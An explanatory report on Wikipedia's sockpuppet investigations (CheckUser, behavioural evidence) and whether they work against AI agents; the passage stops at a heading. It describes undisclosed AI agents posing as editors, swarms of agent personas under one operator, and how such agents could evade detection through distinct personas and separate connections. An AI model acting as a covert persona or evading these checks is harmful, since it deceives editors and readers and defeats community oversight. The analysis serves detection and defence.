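# How volunteer communities detect coordinated inauthentic editing, and whether their methods work against AI agents

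## What sockpuppets are and why wikis are exposed to them

Coordinated inauthentic editing happens when several accounts on a shared website act together while hiding that one person or organisation controls them, or that they have a common purpose. Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers have written since 2001, is the best place to study it, because volunteers also do most of the policing, much of it in public. Over two decades they have learned to identify secretly connected accounts using server records, close reading of the accounts' writing, and some software. They developed these methods to catch people, but in 2026 they began to find AI agents among the accounts, and nobody yet knows how well the methods work on them.

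Wikipedia's large audience makes it a target for manipulation. In *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia*, a guide for the publication Indicator, Mantzarlis (2026) puts the site's traffic at more than 3.5 billion visits in August 2026. He lists political groups, public relations firms and editors sympathetic to authoritarian governments among those who have tried to manipulate it. Errors on Wikipedia can also spread, because automated fact-checking systems often treat its articles as the truth against which they test other claims, as Raszewski and De Kock (2025) point out in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*.

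### How a wiki works

A wiki is a website whose readers can change its pages. Almost anyone can edit almost any Wikipedia article, and the change usually appears at once, without prior approval. This is tolerable because mistakes are easy to undo. Each page has a public history that keeps its earlier versions and lists the time of every edit, the account that made it and the edit summary (the editor's short description of the change). The history links to diffs, which show exactly what each edit added and removed. Each account also has a public list of its edits.

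Discussion is just as visible. Each article has a talk page where editors argue about its contents, and each account has one where others leave questions and warnings. Stanford's *How to Investigate Wikipedia* (2021), a manual by researchers who had studied an editing dispute, recommends checking account talk pages in particular, including old versions, because warnings that an editor deletes remain in the page history.

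Connection data are the exception. People who edited without an account used to leave their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, in the public history. Wikipedia now gives them a temporary account instead. Users who can see the address behind such an account may use it only to investigate and act against vandalism, harassment, spam and other abuse, according to Open Terms Archive's *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*.

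About 800 volunteers on the English edition are administrators. Other editors appoint them, and they can delete pages, protect pages from editing, and block an account, which stops it from editing anything except, in most cases, its own talk page. Their opinions on what an article should say carry no extra weight. Editors decide that by consensus. They give their reasons, and if they can't agree, someone uninvolved reads the discussion and judges which arguments are better. Under Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy, arguments based on the site's rules should ideally decide the outcome, rather than the number of votes. The person judging a discussion may also discount new accounts, especially when many of them arrive with the same opinion.

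A hypothetical case shows why these safeguards are only partial. An editor proposes deleting an article about a small software firm because no independent publication has covered the firm in depth. Two editors agree and one disagrees. The firm's marketing manager then joins the discussion using three accounts. The first, Harbourlight, links to a short newspaper profile. The second, Tarn62, says they own a copy of a printed trade magazine with four pages on the firm. The third, Okapi Jones, writes that she had planned to support deletion, but the magazine changed her mind.

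The count was three to one for deletion and is now four to three for keeping the article. Weighing the arguments instead helps less than one might hope, because the magazine may not exist. The only grounds for believing in it are that one apparently disinterested stranger vouches for it and another finds the first convincing. The administrator who closes the discussion sees a source, someone who vouches for it and someone who changed their mind, just as in an honest discussion that went well. In fact, one interested party is behind all of this, with a citation that nobody can check. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that the pooled judgment of a crowd can beat an expert's, but only if the members judge independently.

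Discounting new accounts would work against the marketing manager only if he had opened his three accounts that week. If he had opened them a year earlier and spent some evenings fixing punctuation in unrelated articles, they would look like regular editors' accounts. Few people go to that trouble over one article about one firm.

### The offence is deception

Wikipedia editors call an account like Tarn62 a sockpuppet, meaning an account that someone uses deceptively while also controlling another. The operator is the person or organisation that controls the accounts, by hand or through software. Wikipedians call the operator a "sockmaster", and researchers often use "puppetmaster". The best-known use of sockpuppets is faking support. Wikipedia's policy also lists evading a block, splitting edits between accounts to hide their pattern, and keeping a "good hand" account for respectable work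 and a "bad hand" account for vandalism. An operator can also use a "strawman sock" to argue the opposing side so stupidly or offensively that onlookers stop supporting it, so accounts under one operator do not always agree with each other.

Having two accounts is no offence in itself. The policy accepts a fairly long list of reasons for it:

- security, such as a spare account for public computers and unsafe networks;
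- privacy, for someone whose family or colleagues know the main account and would object to the topic;
- a clean start under a new name, provided that no block or other sanction is in force and the editor does not go back to the old quarrels;
- replacing an account after losing the password or having it stolen;
- registering a lookalike name so that an impersonator cannot;
- running a bot, testing software, or showing newcomers how the site looks to them;
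- teaching, or holding a post such as resident Wikipedian at a museum.

Most of these accounts should carry a public link to the main one. Privacy accounts are exempt, since a link would defeat their purpose, but their owners must keep them away from the main account's topics and generally out of the site's internal debates. An investigator who proves that two accounts belong to one person must therefore also show that the person used them to mislead. Academic work often omits this second test. Raszewski and De Kock count as a sockpuppet any account whose controller has at least one other, provided the two were ever in use during the same period. This definition includes harmless accounts and excludes an account opened only after the person's previous one was blocked, which Wikipedia's editors do count.

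A meatpuppet is a real, separate person whom someone recruits to support their side on the site. If the marketing manager had asked two colleagues to join the discussion, no server record could have shown that one person ran their accounts, because each colleague would have run their own. The damage to the decision would have been much the same. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, the elected panel that hears the hardest conduct disputes, ruled in 2005 that when it is uncertain whether a party is one user with sockpuppets or several users with similar habits, editors settling the dispute may treat them as one user with sockpuppets. That ruling may matter a good deal for AI agents, because it lets volunteers act on how accounts behave without first establishing who or what is behind them.

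Undisclosed paid editing is a separate offence that often occurs alongside the others. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, allows paid editing if editors disclose who is paying them. A contractor who hides the client breaks that rule even with a single account. Someone who does this for a living has a reason to use several accounts, because if their only account were exposed, every client's article would come under suspicion.

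### What the count of operators leaves out

Mantzarlis, citing Wikipedia's own data, reports that editors have identified almost 28,000 operators of two or more deceptive accounts. The number of sockpuppets is therefore higher, and probably much higher. Raszewski and De Kock collected the public records of confirmed sockpuppets for their research and found 23,610 groups of accounts whose edits they could use. English Wikipedia has about 55.7 million registered accounts, many of them dormant, or roughly 2,000 for every identified operator.

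That ratio is nearly useless as an estimate of how common sockpuppetry is, because volunteers investigate only accounts that somebody has accused. Operators who never arouse suspicion don't appear in the records. Even the share of accusations that turn out to be right is hard to determine. Wikipedia does not archive the cases of wrongly accused accounts together, so Raszewski and De Kock could not calculate the ratio and chose one for their experiments that they call arbitrary. The base rate, the share of examined accounts that really are sockpuppets, is therefore unknown, which limits any claim about how reliable a detection method is.

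A worse problem is that the 28,000 are only the operators who got caught, mostly because their accounts were similar enough for a volunteer to notice. If a method does well on their records, that shows only that it can find operators whom volunteers could already find. The data leave out operators who keep every account distinct, edit patiently and never bring two accounts to the same page, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

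### Four ways a language model can be behind an edit

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. On a wiki, it can read an article, look for sources, make an edit, write the edit summary, answer objections on the talk page and return the next day to do it again. If it keeps notes on its earlier activity, it can also maintain a persona, the identity that an account presents through its interests, style, habits and history. People use "AI on Wikipedia" to refer to several different situations, and the methods for catching sockpuppets apply differently to each.

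The most familiar kind of AI editing is a person pasting text from a chatbot into an article. English Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule against this on 20 March 2026. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that editors may no longer use language models to generate or rewrite article content, with a few exceptions. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* describes one exception, which lets editors ask a model for improvements to their own writing and adopt some after checking them, as long as the model adds no content of its own. A person who pastes in chatbot text still chooses the article, keeps human hours and has one connection at home, so the traces that investigators look for all remain.

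Approved bots are at the other extreme. Each is formally a second account of its operator, but editors accept it because everyone can see whose it is. Wikipedia has long relied on these programs for repetitive chores. Its bot policy requires each one to have its own account, normally with "Bot" in the name, and a user page that identifies the operator, who is responsible for everything it does. A group of experienced volunteers approves each task, usually after a supervised trial, and administrators may block an unapproved bot on sight.

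An undisclosed agent goes through none of this and edits from what looks like an ordinary person's account. In March 2026 volunteers recognised the prose of an account named TomWikiAssist as machine-written, and the agent behind it then admitted what it was. *TomWikiAssist*, an account of the affair in the newsletter The Wikipedian, contrasts this agent with one that never announces itself and edits quietly, one article at a time. Much of the older thinking about bots concerned speed and volume, but an agent can edit at a human pace. Larger operators are involved too. *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (Holt, 2026) reports that the foundation traced unauthorised activity on its platforms to OpenAI's agents. An undisclosed agent breaks the bot rules, but it is a sockpuppet only if its operator also controls another account.

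One operator can also run many AI agents, which is sockpuppetry with much less human labour. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to the responses they get, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They project that a single adversary could run thousands of personas this way. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a later paper with some of the same authors, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) find no clear evidence so far of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams to come first, with people supplying judgment and local knowledge while models supply volume and maintain the personas. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over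 a German wiki site earlier in the year. The incident is only weak evidence that agents could pose as a dozen unconnected editors for a year, which is a very different task from taking over a site.

Volunteers have mostly caught sockpuppet operators because the operators were lazy, had recognizable habits or lacked time. A lazy operator logs in to both accounts from the same place. Others repeat an odd spelling mistake or an edit summary under two names. Lack of time matters most, since somebody with a job cannot give twenty accounts a believable year of unrelated work each. Schroeder and colleagues (2025) write that detecting coordinated accounts generally depends on finding activity too similar to be independent. Methods based on writing style typically also assume that the author is not trying to evade them, which Raszewski and De Kock list as a weakness.

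An AI agent can avoid all of these shortcomings. An operator can give each persona its own vocabulary, subjects and editing hours. A year of correcting commas would bore the marketing manager into giving up, but an agent needs little more than computing time to do it. It is less clear how much operators will use this advantage. They have to set the agents up carefully, and TomWikiAssist's prose gave it away within days. Agents built on the same model may share habits that their operator never notices. Some similarity is also deliberate, because however different Harbourlight, Tarn62 and Okapi Jones become, they are useful to the marketing manager only if they eventually help to keep his article.

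## How a Wikipedia sockpuppet investigation works

Suppose the editor who proposed deleting the software firm's article begins to suspect that Harbourlight, Tarn62 and Okapi Jones are one person. She should open a case at Sockpuppet investigations, a public page where anyone can file a report, rather than make the accusation in the deletion discussion. Wikipedians consider it uncivil to call someone a sockpuppet on a talk page, according to the May 2024 version of Wikipedia's essay on dealing with sockpuppets, and she could get into trouble for it. The volunteers who handle the case decide whether one person controls the accounts and has used them to break the rules, but not whether the firm deserves an article.

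### What goes into a report

When the reporter files a case, she must name the accounts and link to diffs that connect them, according to the rules on Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page as of December 2025. The only exception is for edits that administrators have since deleted, for which she can name the affected pages instead. She files the case under the oldest registered account, here Harbourlight, and normally doesn't tell the accused.

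Her first attempt might read:

> All three accounts want to keep the article, and they all write the same way. Okapi Jones is obviously lying about having changed her mind.

Nobody is likely to act on this, because plenty of unconnected people want to keep any given article, and the claim about writing style leaves someone else to find the evidence. *How to file a good SPI* (May 2024 version), an essay by Blablubbs, a regular at the investigations page, gives the example of two accounts that both find European badgers cute. Many people do, so the shared opinion alone isn't evidence. It becomes evidence if one account tries to call badgers cute in the article's introduction, and the other uses its first edit to support the first account and then keeps restoring the description.

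Blablubbs recommends a bulleted list of unusual, easily checked similarities, each with at least two diffs. The same suspicion then looks like this:

> - Harbourlight (diff), Tarn62 (diff) and Okapi Jones (diff) all write page ranges as "pgs. 14 til 17".
> - Harbourlight added a paragraph about the firm's awards (diff). After another editor removed it, Tarn62 put it back word for word (diff), and Okapi Jones later did the same (diff).
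> - Tarn62 cited a trade magazine in the deletion discussion (diff). Nine minutes later Okapi Jones, who had never joined a deletion discussion before, said she had changed her mind because of the magazine (diff).
> - All three argued for keeping the article as if they were separate people (diff, diff, diff).

Both versions describe the same behavior, but someone unfamiliar with the dispute can check every claim in the second within a few minutes. The last item does little to show that one person runs the accounts, but it is included because the reporter must also show deception.

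She should also consider innocent explanations before filing. Blablubbs points out that five new accounts editing the article on photosynthesis probably belong to a school class, and that two people may make the same language mistakes because they share a first language. Here the obvious alternative is that three employees of the firm each run one of the accounts. They would still be breaking the rules if somebody had recruited them, but an investigator expecting a single operator would be looking for the wrong thing.

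Since November 2025, logged-out editors have had temporary accounts with names such as ~2025-11111-11, and the investigations page asks editors not to report accounts merely for sharing this format. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, reported that only administrators and holders of a new user right would be able to see the IP addresses behind these names. Reporters without this access can no longer see for themselves whether two logged-out editors share an address.

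### Clerks and requests for a technical check

Clerks are experienced volunteers who ask for missing evidence, compare the accounts' behaviour, screen requests for CheckUser and archive finished cases. Those who aren't administrators have to ask one to block accounts.

Using CheckUser, the restricted tool that shows the connection data behind an account, is optional. According to the May 2024 version of Wikipedia's *Sockpuppet investigations/SPI/Guide to filing cases*, volunteers can decide most cases on behaviour alone. Anyone who requests a check must give evidence of abuse and explain why the public evidence isn't enough. The usual reasons are that the behaviour is suspicious but too ambiguous to justify a block, or that the operator probably has "sleepers", further accounts that nobody has reported yet.

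A clerk endorses or declines the request. A checkuser then decides independently whether to run the check, and can refuse even if the clerk endorsed it. Checkusers can also run checks that nobody has requested on the case page. They refuse to check people who ask to be checked to prove their innocence, and they refuse to reveal publicly which IP address an account uses.

Very obvious cases don't need a check of connection data. If a vandal called Examplevandal gets blocked and Examplevandal2 appears a minute later to vandalise the same page, the data would not change anyone's decision. A check would expose private information for no benefit, unless there were reason to suspect sleepers. Wikipedians call a block made in such a case a "duck block", after the saying that what looks and quacks like a duck probably is one. The case may not even need an investigation, since the vandalism is grounds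 for a block on its own. Blablubbs recommends reporting it at the vandalism noticeboard, where administrators respond within minutes, while a sockpuppet case can wait for days or weeks.

The software firm's case is less clear, so the reporter requests a check. She explains that the link to Okapi Jones is weaker than the one between the other two, and that the accounts look prepared in advance. A clerk endorses the request and a checkuser agrees to it.

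The checkuser describes the link between accounts in standard terms: confirmed, likely, possible, unlikely, unrelated or inconclusive. In this case, the checkuser confirms that Harbourlight and Tarn62 are the same user and lists Okapi Jones as a possible match. The checkuser also finds a fourth account, Fennel Row, which has only corrected punctuation so far, and confirms that it belongs to the same user as the first two. These findings are public, but the data behind them stay private. A finding of "unrelated" would not have cleared anybody, because it means only that the tool revealed no connection.

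### Who decides, and what can happen

Any clerk, checkuser or uninvolved administrator can decide a case. Other editors may add evidence and analysis, but the decision doesn't depend on how many of them agree. The checkuser who ran the check often leaves the decision to someone else. On 11 December 2025 the investigations page listed 80 unclosed entries. In 35 of them a checkuser had completed the check, but someone still had to weigh the result against the accounts' behaviour and decide what to do.

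Under the April 2024 version of Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy, the extra accounts should be blocked indefinitely, while any uninvolved administrator can decide what to do about the main one. The administrator in the hypothetical case therefore blocks Tarn62 and Fennel Row indefinitely. Harbourlight has a long record of harmless edits and might have received a shorter block, but the administrator blocks him indefinitely too because of the invented magazine. A technical result of "possible" would not be enough by itself to block Okapi Jones, but she restored the same paragraph and came to Tarn62's support within nine minutes, so the administrator blocks her as well. Another administrator might have waited for more evidence. The essay on dealing with sockpuppets calls a block a radical step that an administrator should take only when very confident of the link, so some suspected accounts stay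 unblocked.

A case can also end without a block. The evidence may be too weak, or one person may own the accounts for a legitimate reason, such as a lost password. An investigation can lead to action elsewhere. For example, an editor who reads the evidence might propose that the community ban the operator.

Editors must not post private information on Wikipedia, so if the reporter had discovered the marketing manager's real name from a professional networking site, she would have had to send it to the checkusers privately. Suspicions about an administrator are also reported privately, by email to the Arbitration Committee. The committee also reviews how checkusers use their tool and publishes the total number of checks. Its *Arbitration Committee/Audit/Statistics* (May 2024 version) notes that a single investigation can involve many checks or none, so the totals don't show how many cases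 there were.

### Cleaning up

Editors should wait for the finding before they undo anything. Once the accounts are blocked, the most urgent task is to correct the deletion discussion, if it is still open. Someone strikes out the three accounts' arguments and notes that they came from blocked sockpuppets, so that the administrator who closes the discussion will ignore them. The count goes back to three for deletion and one for keeping the article. Editors can also remove a comment if nobody has replied to it, or collapse a long, useless exchange under a heading.

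If the discussion has already closed, editors should leave the text alone, because changing it could invalidate the decision. It is better to ask an administrator to restart the discussion, or to request a formal review of the outcome. An operator whose accounts aren't caught before the discussion closes therefore keeps the result until somebody contests it.

The accounts' other edits need more judgement. The essay on dealing with sockpuppets recommends checking a reasonable sample of them and reverting them all only if nothing in the sample seems good. Reverting Fennel Row's comma corrections, for example, would put the errors back.

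Editors are stricter about edits made while evading a block or ban. The April 2024 version of Wikipedia's banning policy lets anyone revert these edits without giving a reason, and the usual limit on repeated reverts doesn't apply. Obvious improvements can stay, but in doubtful cases the presumption is to revert. Another editor may restore a change, but then takes full responsibility for it. The policy explains that it is this strict because some banned editors have made good edits as a tactic, to force the community either to tolerate them or to remove useful work. An AI agent could use the same tactic with very little effort.

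Administrators may also delete a new page without discussion if a blocked or banned user created it while evading the block or ban and nobody else has made substantial edits to it. Wikipedians call this rule G5. The Wikipedia essay *G5 is not a firm rule* (June 2024 version) explains that administrators may use their discretion: obviously helpful pages can stay, but when in doubt the presumption is to delete. G5 would not remove the article on the software firm, even if Harbourlight had written it, because nobody had blocked him at the time. The ordinary deletion discussion still has to decide whether the article stays.

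Clerks or administrators may then put a notice on the blocked accounts' user pages identifying the accounts as sockpuppets. Only blocked accounts may carry this notice. Finally, a clerk checks that nothing remains to be done and archives the case under Harbourlight's name.

Three months later an account called Quayside creates a new article on the firm and cites "pgs. 14 til 17" of the same magazine. The next reporter files under Harbourlight again and has a much easier job, because she can compare Quayside's edits with those of accounts already blocked. G5 now applies, because the marketing manager is evading a block. If checkusers confirm that he has used sockpuppets on two separate occasions after his original indefinite block, while that block is still in force, he is automatically banned from the whole site.

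### Where AI agents strain the procedure

An investigation normally starts when a person notices something. The reporter was suspicious because three strangers arrived in a discussion she was following, and the rules forbid checkusers to go "fishing" through connection data without good cause to suspect a particular account. Software has begun to find some suspicious accounts, though people still decide what to do about them. *Display suggested investigations to CheckUsers* (2025), a record on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public site where Wikimedia's developers track their work, describes a plan to use signals already available on the platform to bring suspicious accounts to checkusers' attention. The *Suggested investigations* task on the same site describes how the developers planned to test the tool. It would open cases out of sight at first, so that staff could make sure there were not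 too many and that a random sample was worth acting on. The developers finished the main project and were still extending the tool in March 2026, according to Phabricator.

The procedure also works best when investigators have a known earlier account to compare with. Quayside was easy to catch because the marketing manager had kept the same habits and the same magazine. A newly created group of AI agents has no archive, so investigators can compare its members only with each other, as they did with Harbourlight and Tarn62. Even after a successful case, the archive may be less useful than it is against a person, because the operator can replace the whole set of personas. If the new accounts also push for an article on the same firm, though, investigators can still start from that.

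Agents most strain the assumption that accounts arrive in small numbers. People have strained it before. Wikipedia's draft proposal on sock farming (June 2024 version) describes operators who create many accounts, give each an editing history, and hold them in reserve for later misuse or for sale to undisclosed paid editors. Agents can build those histories, but volunteers still have to read them at the same speed as before. The strong report above needed eleven diffs for three accounts. At that rate, a report on forty accounts would need nearly 150, and somebody would have to open them all. If the forty accounts shared an internet connection, one check might expose most of them, as it exposed Fennel Row. Otherwise, volunteers would have to link them one at a time by behaviour.

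## Connection data: what CheckUser can and cannot show

Wikipedia keeps a private record of the connection used for each saved edit, and the CheckUser tool searches these records. It can link accounts that have nothing visible in common, as it linked Fennel Row's comma corrections to the marketing manager. But it can also find nothing useful about two accounts that obviously belong together. The result depends largely on how many other people use the same connection and the same kind of device.

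### What the servers record

The most important connection data in CheckUser is the IP address. CheckUser also shows the user agent, a line of text that gives the name and version of the browser and the operating system. A sender can fake this line. One of English Wikipedia's checkusers, commenting on Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add more browser signals to client hints pipeline*, called such fakes "quite common" and said that a very old browser version often reveals them.

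If the edit passed through a proxy (a computer that forwards other people's traffic), the record may also contain a forwarding header, which lists the addresses along the route. The tool's manual, Meta-Wiki's *Ajutor:CheckUser*, gives an example with four addresses: two private addresses inside the editor's network, the public address of a company or internet provider, and the address of a Wikimedia server. The private addresses can help a checkuser tell apart two people who share a public address, but a sender can forge this header too.

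User agents have become less detailed. A discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator explains that checkusers relied on the lost details to find sockpuppets, so CheckUser now also collects "client hints", which are browser-reported details such as the device model and exact software versions. By default the tool hides some common values, such as a 64-bit processor. According to MediaWiki's *Extension:CheckUser*, the software's documentation, values like these help only when they are rare.

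Wikimedia Phabricator's *CheckUser* task describes three more items that developers added in April 2026. One is a score, where above 80 suggests that a browser sent the edit and below 20 suggests a script. The other two are fingerprints, short codes computed from the way the sender's software opens a connection and formats its requests. *JA3/JA4 fingerprint*, a guide by Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, explains that each type of browser, bot or application connects in its own way. A fingerprint therefore identifies a kind of program, and everyone who uses that program may have the same one. In June 2026 one checkuser complained on Wikimedia Phabricator that the codes mostly got in the way, because the only part a person could read was the language setting.

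The software deletes these records after 90 days by default, so most of the connection data for an account used over several years will be gone. Suppose the marketing manager registered Tarn62 at the office and never used it there again. Three months later, the record linking it to the office would be gone, though its public edits would remain. He opened Quayside three months after the blocks, at about the time the records of Harbourlight's last edits expired. Unless a checkuser had kept notes, there might be little to compare Quayside with except the public edits.

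### From account to address and back

CheckUser offers two basic searches. One lists the IP addresses an account has used, and the other lists the accounts that edited from a given address, along with their edits.

In the software firm's case, the checkuser starts with Harbourlight and finds a home broadband address. A search on that address brings up Tarn62 and Fennel Row, an account nobody had reported. For each account, the results list its first and last edit times from that address, the number of edits, and up to ten recent user agents. Harbourlight and Tarn62 took turns editing, within minutes of each other, on the same model of laptop with the same slightly outdated browser.

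The second search can also cover a range of neighbouring addresses, up to 65,536 at once under IPv4, the older and more common numbering system. This is useful because a household's address may change. Under the newer system, IPv6, a single customer can have a large block of addresses, and the manual suggests checking the entire block.

### How much a match is worth

The manual warns that CheckUser "is not magic wiki pixie dust". According to the manual, similar editing is the important evidence, and a matching IP address is an extra that may or may not add much.

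A shared address is strong evidence only if few people could have used it. Perhaps three people live at the marketing manager's home, and it would be quite a coincidence if two of them had independently taken an interest in the same obscure firm. A school, a mobile network or a large proxy can put hundreds or thousands of people behind one address. The manual therefore recommends finding out who runs a proxy and how big that organisation is.

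Timing matters too, because many providers reassign addresses from one customer to another, some every day and others hardly ever. If Tarn62 had used Harbourlight's address a week after Harbourlight did, the address might have belonged to a different household by then. The manual advises caution unless the two accounts were active at nearly the same time.

Different addresses prove even less. Someone who edits on a laptop at home and then on a phone on the train uses two connections within an hour, without trying to hide anything. In *Trust and Safety Product 1/2*, a talk at Wikimania, the Wikimedia movement's conference, in 2024, Wikimedia Foundation staff said that IP addresses were becoming less useful for identifying individuals and that blocking them increasingly affected innocent people.

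Accurate data don't always show who did what. If three employees of the software firm had edited from the office, they would have shared an address and might well have had the same model of company laptop and the same browser. The results could look much like those for one person with three accounts. CheckUser can't distinguish the two cases, so it helps that the Arbitration Committee's 2005 ruling lets editors treat such a group as one user.

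### From "confirmed" to "unrelated"

A checkuser sums all this up in one of the standard verdicts. These are verbal judgments with no fixed probabilities, and the software firm's case shows roughly how they differ.

"Confirmed" fits Harbourlight and Tarn62 because their address, device and timing all match. If they had used the same unusual laptop and the same small local provider, but never the same address, "likely" might have been better. Okapi Jones edited from a popular phone on a mobile network that serves the whole region. That could be the marketing manager or any of thousands of other people, so the checkuser calls the link "possible".

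"Unlikely" means that the data mostly suggest different people, for example because the accounts were active at the same hours from distant countries. "Unrelated" means that the checkuser found no technical link. "Inconclusive" means that the data are too poor to support any conclusion, perhaps because both accounts used large proxies.

When a CheckUser result is "confirmed", volunteers still have to judge from the public edits whether there was deception. One person with two devices and two connections can easily come out as "unrelated".

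Other editors mostly have to trust the checkuser's verdict, which may be unfair to the accused. The manual generally allows a checkuser to name the country an account edits from, or its internet provider if the provider is so large that naming it wouldn't identify anyone. When in doubt, the manual advises checkusers to give no details and answer like a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy that gives vague stock replies.

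### Why checkusers may not search freely

The rule against "fishing" forbids running the second search on every address to see which accounts turn up together. This is partly for privacy, because each search can expose people whom nobody suspects of anything, including those with a legitimate privacy account.

Another reason is that among millions of accounts, many pairs will share an address by accident, for instance on campuses and phone networks. When a reporter has already noticed that two accounts defend the same paragraph in the same odd wording, a shared address is a second piece of evidence. In a blind search it would be the only evidence, and most of the matching pairs might be innocent.

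The tool logs every search and the reason the checkuser typed in, so that others can review it later. The log can't prevent a bad search, but reviewers do notice some of them afterwards. According to the documentation, a checkuser could enter "I feel like it" and the software would not distinguish this from a valid reason. In May 2025 the Arbitration Committee learned that a Wikimedia Foundation employee had run mass checks on English Wikipedia, and it raised concerns. The Signpost reported that the foundation gave the committee its reasons in confidence. Ordinary editors learned of the checks at the end of July, but not the reasons for them.

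### Temporary accounts

Until late 2025, anyone could do a crude version of this work on people who edited without logging in, because their IP addresses were public. The Signpost reported that English Wikipedia would replace the addresses with temporary accounts on 4 November 2025. Wikipedia's temporary accounts page gives privacy and security as the reasons, and mentions editors who risk persecution in places hostile to the site.

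Users who may see the IP addresses behind temporary accounts can list every temporary account that edited from a given address. According to Open Terms Archive's summary, the revised rules also let these users have addresses displayed automatically while they investigate. But they may not link a temporary account to its address in a public block reason. A volunteer may therefore know why two accounts match but be unable to show another volunteer why.

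Temporary accounts had few measurable effects at first. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* compares the 30 days up to 31 October 2025 with the 30 days from 13 November on English Wikipedia and three other large wikis, using the same dates in earlier years as a baseline. The analysts found no significant change in the number of edits, new registrations or blocks, or in the share of edits from people who weren't logged in. Blocks of IP addresses became a smaller share of all blocks, as one would expect now that administrators can block the temporary account.

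This is reassuring about vandalism but less so about sockpuppets, because the number of blocks can stay the same while each one takes more work, and a month is too short to learn much about patient operators. The change makes little direct difference to an operator who uses only registered accounts, because those accounts' IP addresses were never public.

### Leads from software

The second recent change affects registered accounts more. The suggested investigations feature groups suspicious accounts into cases and brings them to checkusers' attention, so checkusers no longer have to wait for someone to file a report. Developers were working on it by August 2025. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Instrumentation for Suggested Investigations*, it was producing data from live wikis by late October.

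MediaWiki's *CheckUser* configuration file shows that the software looks for warning signs when someone registers an account or saves an edit. These signs are mostly secret. In a Wikimedia Phabricator thread, one developer declined to discuss some of the tool's limitations publicly. That is sensible, since operators can read Phabricator too, but it means outsiders can't judge whether the tool would detect a group of AI agents.

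Examining connection data in a suggested case counts as an ordinary logged check, and the developers planned to let checkusers cite the case as their reason, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. Wikimedia's researchers had earlier considered a program that would predict outright whether an account was a sockpuppet. According to Wikimedia's research pages, they leaned against it because it would likely raise false alarms and would probably find accounts that were obviously abusive and merely happened to be sockpuppets.

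Wikimedia Phabricator's *Create a filter to filter out cases with no users blocked* describes a way for checkusers to select suggested cases in which at least one account is already blocked, since these are probably quicker to resolve. But a checkuser who relies on the filter will skip groups in which no account has been blocked yet, such as a new set of AI agents.

It is unclear how well the feature works because the task gives no results. The developers planned to measure how many checkusers returned to the feature within a week, how many closed at least one case, and what share of cases closed within 48 hours. They also wanted to know whether the cases were valid, which matters more.

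Wikimedia has had more encouraging results with hCaptcha, a commercial service that tries to tell people from bots. In May 2026, Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026) reported, without giving figures, that a trial on English, French, Japanese and a few other Wikipedias had detected and deterred some automated abuse and given checkusers new signals to investigate. Wikimedia decided to extend hCaptcha to all its wikis over the following weeks.

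### Agents in the cloud and at home

What CheckUser can reveal about an AI agent depends on where the agent's browser or script runs. Wikipedia's servers record the IP address of the machine that sends the edit, but not which company's model wrote the text. The address can hint at that company only if it also runs the machine.

If the marketing manager ran an agent on his own laptop, its edits would come from his home IP address and perhaps his usual browser, so they would look like edits by a person at home. If he ran twenty personas there, the language model could write as twenty different people, but their edits would share his internet connection, so a single check could link them just as if he had typed every edit himself.

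Agents can also run on machines in a data centre. The manual calls edits from hosting companies highly suspicious and says they almost always come from compromised servers, though it says an editor may have a legitimate account on the machine. Commercial agents weaken that presumption, because a customer can rent one that edits from a data centre without compromising a server. A data-centre address is still a useful clue. If Tarn62 claimed to be a pensioner editing from his kitchen but used only a hosting company's addresses, a checkuser would want to know why. The explanation may be innocent, such as a privacy service that routes his traffic through a data centre.

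It is harder to show that several agents have the same operator. Suppose four accounts edit from neighbouring cloud addresses, with the same fingerprint and scores that suggest a script. They may all belong to the marketing manager, or they may belong to unrelated people, since a cloud provider rents out the same range to many customers and people who use the same agent product may have the same fingerprint. A retired teacher who gets an agent to correct spelling could match the manager's accounts on all these points, even if their only connection is that they chose the same supplier.

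A checkuser would need something that the supplier's other customers don't share. If the four accounts kept using one address over several weeks, and no other account ever used it, that would be much stronger evidence than a shared range. The hosting company may know who rented the machine, but volunteers can't force it to tell them. Administrators can block the whole range, but that also shuts out anyone else who edits from it.

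More detailed device data might not solve this. In the project where the checkuser complained of faked user agents, researchers designed a score for how similar two devices are. In a rough demonstration, the score was still 96.88% after a developer removed one font from a device's list and slightly changed its model and software versions. The proposal involved collecting each browser's list of fonts and a code based on how it draws an image, which one participant called "a massive overreach" because editors could not opt out. The researchers tested their method partly on invented data and recommended a version for production, but the project's record shows no launch. A high score could be quite informative for ordinary laptops, but cloud machines are often copies of one template, so those of two unrelated customers might score as nearly identical.

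The new browser score has a different weakness. An agent that operates a normal browser might well get a high score, because its edits come from a real browser. An agent that sends its edits through a script may get a low score, as approved bots presumably do.

A careful operator can also avoid the cloud and give each persona an ordinary consumer connection. CheckUser would then show different providers and devices, and a competent checkuser might report that the accounts were unrelated. Keeping this up is more expensive than writing the personas' edits, and using the same connection for two accounts even once can expose them. The evidence of that mistake lasts only about 90 days, so somebody has to suspect one of the accounts before then. Unless software has flagged the account, that suspicion has to come from what it does in public.

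## Behavioural evidence and how much weight it bears

An account's public edits stay in its history long after the software has deleted the connection data, so a volunteer can compare a new account with one that an administrator blocked ten years ago. According to Wikipedia's essay on dealing with sockpuppets, this comparison is the most important tool for linking accounts, although it is inexact.

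A similarity between accounts is informative if unrelated editors rarely share it. Harbourlight and Tarn62 both end their sentences with full stops, but so do most editors, so this doesn't help an investigator link them. Both also occasionally write "pgs. 14 til 17", which is much better evidence because hardly anyone else does.

### What investigators look for

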